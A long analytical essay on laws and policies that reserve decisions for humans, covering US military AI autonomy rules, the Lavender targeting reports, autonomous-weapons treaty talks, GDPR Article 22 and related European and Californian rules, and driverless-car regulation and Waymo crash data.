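On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would meet that standard, so the memorandum doesn't call for a person to approve each strike. It mentions human oversight only once, in a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it.

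Some of the other provisions would make it harder for a supplier to do what Anthropic did. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. Some of this is reasonable, because a company that can switch off a weapon in wartime has a power that voters never gave it. But the provisions also remove suppliers as a possible source of rules requiring human decisions, while the Pentagon is revising its own policy.

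The 90 days ended on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No public report of a new directive seems to have appeared, so the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. But the department had approved the targeting doctrine without announcing it, and it could have issued a new directive the same way.

NSPM-11 introduces a requirement that the Pentagon reconsider its rules every year as the technology advances, whereas China's Supreme People's Court ruled out AI judges however advanced the technology becomes. The annual reviews could tighten the Pentagon's rules if new systems proved dangerous, but they seem more likely to loosen them because the memorandum's first aim is faster adoption.

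### What Congress has proposed

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the short deadline. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly-fire deaths among American troops and civilian deaths in countries that host American bases. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to expel American forces. He asked for answers by June 26 but had not received any when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

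The letter appeals mainly to military interests, which may persuade officers who care little about the ethical debate. Gallego made a different argument when he told NOTUS that if AI takes people out of the decision, "it becomes easier to kill people", and so easier to go to war. This objection would grow stronger as the weapons improved, even though greater reliability would answer much of his letter.

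The Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid planning attacks with AI unless the plans incorporate "appropriate levels of human judgment", and require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

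The nuclear provision requires a human decision, but the provision on attacks only repeats a vague phrase from the Pentagon's directive, which neither text explains. The provision on attacks would still improve on the directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. It would also apply to planning, which the directive mostly does not cover because it focuses on weapons.

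Republicans have concerns too, but not all of them want firm limits. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota expects any policy on AI to be outdated within six months, and he told NOTUS that the discussion has to include what America's adversaries are doing.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and other autonomous systems to all the armed forces. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a shift from a few very expensive weapons to many cheap ones. The command does not exist yet. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo that sets a January 7 deadline for choosing a commander and an October 1, 2027, date for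 the command to begin operating.

The president can create a command without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its commander. The budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate's defence bill proposes a similar command with more limited purchasing powers, so the two branches disagree more about how to set up the command than about whether to have one. The Army has already ordered its units to speed up work on several kinds of autonomous equipment for fiscal year 2028, including what it calls "autonomous fires".

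None of this changes who may approve a strike, but it does create a large organisation whose budget and careers depend on autonomous systems, while the office that promotes responsible AI is mostly empty. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the planners wrote that they will use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to expand. Combat quickly shows when a drone misses, but it is a worse test of whether the drone hit the right people, because it may be impossible to investigate what the drone destroyed.

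### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known account of how people approve AI-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a program called Lavender, which used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

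According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. After the army checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were linked to armed groups, it allowed its staff to treat the list much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Officers also said that the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single low-ranking militant.

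The army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets legal requirements. Outsiders have not been able to determine which account is correct, because the evidence consists of anonymous testimony and official statements.

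If the officers' figures are right and the error rate on the whole list matched the sample, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no link to the armed groups. Checking everyone for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work for one person. Confirming that a target is a man would catch the errors where the program had marked a woman or a child, but would miss nearly all the others. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these figures aren't a count of deaths.

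As with Cigna's batch denials, a person was formally in the loop but did almost no review. The officers had a little more time than Cigna's doctors, but a mistake could kill an entire family, and nobody can appeal a strike afterwards. The legal duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. It is hard to argue that the officers could not have been given longer, since the 20 seconds resulted from how many targets commanders wanted and how many people they assigned to check them.

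The army decided separately how many civilian deaths it would accept. The officers say commanders set those limits as a general policy for whole classes of target. A more accurate Lavender would have put fewer civilians on the list, but it would not have changed how many of a militant's neighbours a strike was allowed to kill.

Under Directive 3000.09, a program like Lavender would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. A person approved each target, and other people dropped the bombs. A treaty that banned only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would probably not cover it either.

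### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine the pressure on the human role comes from radio jamming. Reuters cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there. The figure covers drones of every kind, so it does not show that autonomous ones are common. But a pilot needs a radio link to the drone, and each side jams the other's links, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is useful even if its software assesses targets less reliably than a pilot does.

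In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. Each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, recognise and rank targets with its own camera, and explode on impact. By the Pentagon's definitions, the drones would be semi-autonomous weapons because a person had chosen the targets.

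An operator who loses the link to a drone can no longer call off the attack if a bus drives up to the targeted aircraft. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or so of firing. The longer a drone flies without contact, the more likely the scene has changed since the operator decided to attack.

Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone Russia began using in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is a party to the war, and its description doesn't show how often the drone works this way or hits the wrong target.

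Outsiders generally struggle to tell whether a weapon operated autonomously. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Owners can set up the same drone to operate autonomously in one mission and not in the next, and the wreckage may look the same either way.

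### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The members held their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty to ban or restrict such weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relying on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

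In a 2018 paper for the talks, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that kept learning on their own. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

The delegates agreed on a compromise on November 21 after a dispute over wording. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

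The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. This would allow defences that shoot down missiles but prohibit a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself. The ban on targeting people would still apply as AI improves, because it would not depend on accuracy. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover fewer weapons as the technology became more reliable.

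In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. The consensus rule is a bigger problem than lack of support, because it gives a veto to the states most likely to build autonomous weapons. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), some official sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Some observers and former officers now suggest preparing to negotiate outside this framework. States did that with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty.

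### Whether speed and rivalry will remove the person

One argument for removing human approval is that machines fight too fast for people to keep up. This is already true when many missiles approach a ship at once. Nobody has time to approve each shot, so the directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review. But these weapons fire at objects rather than people, and protect a known place. When an army plans to bomb a building, someone usually has time to check whether it is a school.

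In attacks, much of the time pressure comes from the number of drones each operator controls. If one operator controls 20 drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, she has 15 seconds for each decision. With four operators, each would have a minute. The American defence company Anduril advertises teams of drones commanded by a single operator, and a military that buys drones because they are cheap will not want to hire three more people for every 20 of them. The cost of real review is a problem for armies, as it was for Cigna, but an army can also lose a target while the operator is thinking.

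Rivalry makes human approval harder to preserve, since a commander who insists on it may lose to one who doesn't. Doctors and insurers also face competition, but it doesn't put their lives at risk. The April doctrine cites "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as a reason full autonomy may become necessary. However, an enemy's autonomous weapons create this pressure only if they work, and the V2U hasn't been publicly shown to. Each side must also distinguish soldiers from civilians, even if its enemy is careless about doing so.

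One reason to expect militaries to keep people in charge is that commanders want weapons that do what they intend, and there is good evidence for this. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, yet most militaries have kept people in charge of most attacks since then. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether each one attacks. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told NOTUS he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Even so, he wants Congress to write the human role into law.

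Reliability is also harder to prove in war than in medicine because an enemy, unlike a patient, will try to defeat the software with decoys, jamming and hacked data, and will change tactics once the old ones fail. A model that does very well in tests may do badly in its first week of combat.

But this reply supports keeping the human role only while the machines remain unreliable. Once a drone had performed well in several campaigns, the same commanders would have reason to let it choose its targets, and the Autonomous Warfare Command's planners intend to expand whatever performs well. Commanders would still want control, but they can have it by choosing where and when the weapons fight. They don't need to approve each target, just as they don't now approve every shot their soldiers fire.

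Jamming is probably the strongest pressure to drop human approval, because it makes approval impossible at the moment of attack. Commanders must then choose between a drone that decides for itself and one that is useless. They can still require human approval where the link is secure or the target is fixed, and they have the most reason to require it where a mistake would be a disaster, as with nuclear weapons. On a jammed front line, an army that requires approval must give up some attacks that its enemy may be willing to make.

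## The European right to a human decision and laws on automated dismissal

Most of the rules described so far reserve one kind of decision for a person, such as a criminal sentence or a prescription. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is more general. It has applied since May 2018 and covers a bank that refuses a loan as well as a taxi app that drops a driver. Britain has since replaced its version with a looser one, and the EU is debating changes too. Several American states have started to require human review of workplace decisions.

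### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Cancelling a welfare payment has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of decisions with a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation would rarely have either effect.

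The article has three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

These exceptions let software fully replace the human decision-maker, because a person gets involved only after the decision and only on request. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants and 5% of them object, the share that Cigna expected to appeal its batch denials. An employee would then review 500 refusals and leave 9,500 unreviewed.

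The word "solely" creates another gap because, read literally, it would let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, which first dealt with the problem in detail in 2023.

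### The SCHUFA and Uber rulings

The German credit bureau SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores. The Court reasoned that under a narrower reading, nobody could give the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that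 companies must obey even if nobody invokes it.

The SCHUFA ruling may become more important as scores improve, because lenders have more reason to rely on accurate scores, and the more heavily they rely on them, the more clearly Article 22 applies. But it is difficult to prove how much a score mattered. A bank that also looks at income and account history can call the score one factor among several, much as the judge in *Loomis* said that COMPAS only corroborated his findings.

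The Uber case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whom the company had shut out of its app after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its specialists had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for most of the decisions in dispute, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation of how the software had reached its conclusions.

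Uber had to prove that the review was real, which mattered a great deal. The patients suing UnitedHealth, by contrast, have spent years trying to obtain the internal records that would show what its medical directors did. A company that has to show that its reviewers had real influence has a reason to keep evidence of it, and will find that evidence hard to produce if reviewers get only a few seconds per case.

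### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22 had generally banned significant decisions made by software alone, with three exceptions. A company may now let software make most of these decisions without meeting an exception, though strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene.

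In another respect the Act is firmer than Article 22, because it counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A person's signature alone therefore doesn't take the decision outside the rules. This nearly writes the Uber ruling into statute. However, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without a new act.

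The government said the whole bill would be worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years, and that the change on automated decisions would help businesses innovate. Opponents such as the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, objected that people would have to discover and challenge unfair decisions themselves. Evidence from American insurance supports this objection, since most patients whose insurers refused them admission to a nursing facility never appealed.

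### The European Commission's rewrite

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws that would rewrite Article 22. The amendment would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed in the same three situations as before.

The Commission's proposal would also change the contract exception. On a strict reading of the current text, full automation is "necessary" for a contract only if no less automated method would work. A bank employee can nearly always assess a loan application, so the exception would rarely apply. Under the proposed wording, it would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

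| | GDPR, Article 22 | British Act of 2025 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Council draft, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, except for most uses of sensitive data | Allowed in three situations | Ban with three exceptions |
| Contract exception | Decision must be "necessary" | Not needed for most decisions | Applies even if a person could decide | Same idea, but in a recital |
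| Human intervention on request | Yes, with separate safeguards where a law authorises the decision | Yes | As in the GDPR | As in the GDPR |

The change to the contract exception matters more than the change from a ban to a permission, which leaves the three situations the same. A lender must decide whether to lend before it signs a contract. If automating that decision no longer has to be necessary, nearly every credit decision could qualify for the exception. Uber could likewise argue that it has to check for fraud to carry out its contracts with drivers.

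The European digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the rewrite would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate paper, EDRi (2026) warned that the changed necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Supporters can fairly reply that a strict necessity test makes little sense for a company that handles thousands of small applications a day, and that applicants could still ask for a person.

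The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted part of the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed in April that the text kept the ban and its limited exceptions. But under recital 38 of the same text, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without full automation. Companies would therefore get much of what the Commission had offered them, but through a recital, which guides the courts without binding them as an article does.

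The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), left Article 22 and the recital unchanged from the previous draft. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't mention Article 22 in its summary of that position, which suggests that the compromise survived.

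That is not certain, because the Council changed other parts of the text after June. The June draft left out a proposed article on using personal data for AI. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the privacy group noyb, the October text restored a version of it.

None of this is law yet. As of late November 2026, negotiations still depended on the European Parliament adopting a position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Paypers reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

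### The AI Act's power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. These include many systems used to hire and dismiss workers, judge creditworthiness, grade students or assist courts. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do: understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

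Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, stresses that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present for every decision. Someone who supervises the system and can step in could therefore be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Except in some police and border work, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

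Article 22 mainly concerns decisions that nobody reviewed properly. Article 14 also applies when a manager makes the final choice. It requires that her software let her understand and reject its advice, but it doesn't require her to do either in any particular case.

A regulator can check that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily check whether she would notice a mistake. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Requiring people to stay alert to this bias doesn't make them alert. An overseer who hasn't seen an error in months also gets little practice at finding one, and Bauer argues that the ability to override a system decays when the system is good.

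Companies may also have trouble finding suitable overseers. In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) observes that the law doesn't say exactly who the overseer should be. She says that some firms now rehire senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She also cites a report by the technology news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Like the judges' assistants who used chatbots for drafting, these contractors gave a machine the work they had been hired to do.

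The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July kept the duty of oversight but delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, Article 22 and national employment laws provide most of the protection for a European worker whose employer wants software to dismiss her.

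### California and the robo boss

U.S. states have been adding requirements for human review. On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

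National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't discipline or dismiss him based on the flag. As with Catherine Taylor's background check, a person can discover a fact the software lacked.

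But the law doesn't require the reviewer to look beyond the data the software used. She may corroborate the decision with that data "or" with other information, such as personnel files or interviews. If she checked only the timecards, she would see the same absences and confirm the mistake. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the reviewer must bring her own evidence, a stricter requirement than the one in the law.

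The "primarily" level covers decisions that a person makes while depending heavily on a machine. Article 22 came to cover such decisions only through the SCHUFA and Uber rulings. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers have an incentive to describe their software as just one source of advice. If they admit to relying on it primarily, they must also tell the worker so in writing and, on request, describe the data about her that it used.

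American employment law limits the protection further. Employers in California, as in most states, can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. Managers who can't corroborate the software's output could still use their own judgment to dismiss the worker. SB 947 therefore mainly protects workers whose employers, knowing the facts, would have kept them.

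### How the bill became narrower

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill would also have covered decisions such as hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors. In most cases, employers would have had to notify workers before using such a system, not only afterwards.

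In *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, Elletson (2025) reports that Governor Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools. He also thought forthcoming state privacy rules would cover part of the problem.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 7. They argued that treating contractors like employees would make contractors more expensive for small firms, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The 2026 law leaves contractors out. Uber's drivers in California are generally contractors under state law, so the law wouldn't protect drivers like those who won in Amsterdam. CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, still warned in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the narrower law would add significant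 new obligations on top of existing regulations.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million workers, sponsored SB 947. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said in a California Senate press release that the state should not have workplaces "where humans are fired by AI". Unions see human review as a vital protection against job loss, according to Khan's overview of American legislation in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026).

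SB 947 does little for that second aim. It requires a person to take part in a dismissal but doesn't require a person to do the work afterwards, so an employer can automate a whole department and have a manager approve the layoffs. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose in the notice of a mass layoff that automation caused it and to list the jobs and tasks affected, but it doesn't stop the layoff.

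### Other American laws and bills

Khan sorts the American measures into four kinds. The examples below are hers, and the last three are bills, not laws.

| Kind | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Virginia HB 1642, passed in 2025 | Some human involvement in critical criminal-justice decisions |
| Worker in command | Right to Override Act, a federal bill | Health workers may reject clinical software's advice when that is best for the patient |
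| Independent evaluation | Washington SB 5956 | Schools must investigate before they discipline a student on the basis of a prediction |
| Reserved tasks | Illinois SB 3702 | AI may not carry out nursing assessments, triage or discharge decisions |

The last kind comes closest to what unions want, because it protects the work itself. It is also the most likely to become a burden as machines improve, since it bars them from the task however well they perform it. The state laws on insurance denials include both weak and strong versions of human review.

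An early version of SB 1011, a California bill on critical infrastructure, would have prohibited performance measures that push workers to accept a model's recommendation. NaviHealth's 1% target is one such measure. A later version dropped the provision but still gave workers "unimpeded authority" to override the model, which they are less likely to use if their bonuses depend on accepting its recommendations.

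Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That would keep a nurse from taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. But if the bill also protected a nurse who ignored an obvious error, it would remove one of the reasons for requiring her approval.

### Whether better systems drove the loosening

The European changes came mainly from concern about cost and competitiveness. The Commission said its package was meant "to boost tech competitiveness and save money for EU businesses" (quoted in Jaeger, 2026, *The European Commission's Digital Package*). The package is part of a programme that aims to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, with a target of 35% for smaller firms (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*).

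The Commission also didn't carry out a study that could have shown that automated decisions had improved. In its June note, the Council complained that the lack of an impact assessment made the proposal harder to examine. The Commission didn't base its case on a finding that credit software now made fewer mistakes than loan officers, though such a finding would have been a good reason to relax Article 22.

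The reasons for delaying the AI Act were partly practical. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist yet, so some delay was reasonable. Another motive was to reduce companies' costs. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* quotes a minister from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, praising the deal for cutting companies' recurring administrative costs. It also describes heavy lobbying by technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

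Better AI probably contributed indirectly to these changes. Governments worry more about falling behind in AI because it has become more useful, and a ban on automated decisions costs companies more when software can handle more of them. But the cost argument applies even when the software decides badly. Neither the British Act nor the Commission's rewrite of Article 22 would require a company to show that its software decides at least as well as the employee it replaces.

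## Drivers and airline pilots

Researchers can measure how well software drives more easily than how well it chooses whom to fire or refuse a loan, because they can count a driverless car's crashes and compare them with human drivers'. Several countries and many American states no longer require a human driver. Airliners must still have two pilots, although software already does most of the routine flying.

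### How the driver became optional

Lawmakers wrote traffic law assuming that every car had a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that covers most of Europe, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Rules on driving licences, drunk driving and stopping after an accident also make sense only for a person.

Since an amendment to the treaty took effect in July 2022, a car meets the requirement for a driver if it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical standards and national law. The exception applies only within the country that passed that law, so each member can still require a human driver.

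The United States does not belong to this treaty, and its states decide who may drive. California's legislature put the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of driverless cars in 2012. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to test its cars with a safety driver, and then with nobody at the wheel, before it applies to offer a commercial service. The company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

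Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027.

### Who answers for a driverless car

Under the British Act, each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the car drives. This is usually the manufacturer or the software developer. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. She loses that protection if the car properly warns her to take over and she doesn't. When nobody is in that seat, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the car. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer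 pay injured people first and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer.

The British immunity is a good answer to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. It would protect someone like the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after Uber's 2018 crash, except in the moments after a request to take over. At that point, the driver may have been reading for an hour and know little about the road. Utah's draft law on clinical AI also puts liability on whoever controls the system.

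California allowed driverless cars on the road before it had worked out how to punish their traffic violations. According to the car site AutoSpies, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not issue a ticket, because the law on moving violations applied only to human drivers. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The legal blog Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer must normally respond within 72 hours.

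The notice carries no fine, according to another car site, Wheelfront, so a company faces a lighter penalty than a person would for running a single red light. But California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) warns that a company may lose its permit if it fails to submit a notice to the DMV on time. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. These measures could cost a company far more than traffic fines.

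Driverless cars still need people to support them, though fewer than when each car had a driver, and California is adding requirements for those people. Waymo's cars can request guidance from remote staff when they get stuck, and some of those staff work abroad. From July 2028, a new state law will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American licence, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies will also need local technicians who can reach a stranded car.

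### Whether driverless taxis are safer

Much of the early research on Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came from Waymo itself. The newest independent comparison is a July 2026 preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas and years.

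The main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report even a light scrape to the federal government, while people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough to report, even counting the doubtful cases. They then compared the driverless Waymo crashes in this group with human drivers' police-reported crashes, leaving out motorways because driverless Waymos did not yet operate there.

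| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 190 crashes, compared with Waymo's 64. Austin's two crashes are too few to support a conclusion about that city.

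The injury rate was 81% lower, but that figure overstates the software's safety benefit, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to correct for empty cars using reports from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the difference.

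No driverless Waymo had a fatal crash in the study period. But human drivers have only about one fatal crash per 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than people would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the fleet has since driven much further, passing 200 million miles in February 2026.

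The companies also write the crash accounts that the comparison depends on. Jang used a language model to identify from such accounts which vehicle had struck the other. Separate records of where the cars were damaged indicated that it was the automated vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it in only seven of those. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they had to work from the same kind of text. Waymo also supplied the mileage, and other companies publish little or none, so the result can't be applied to their cars.

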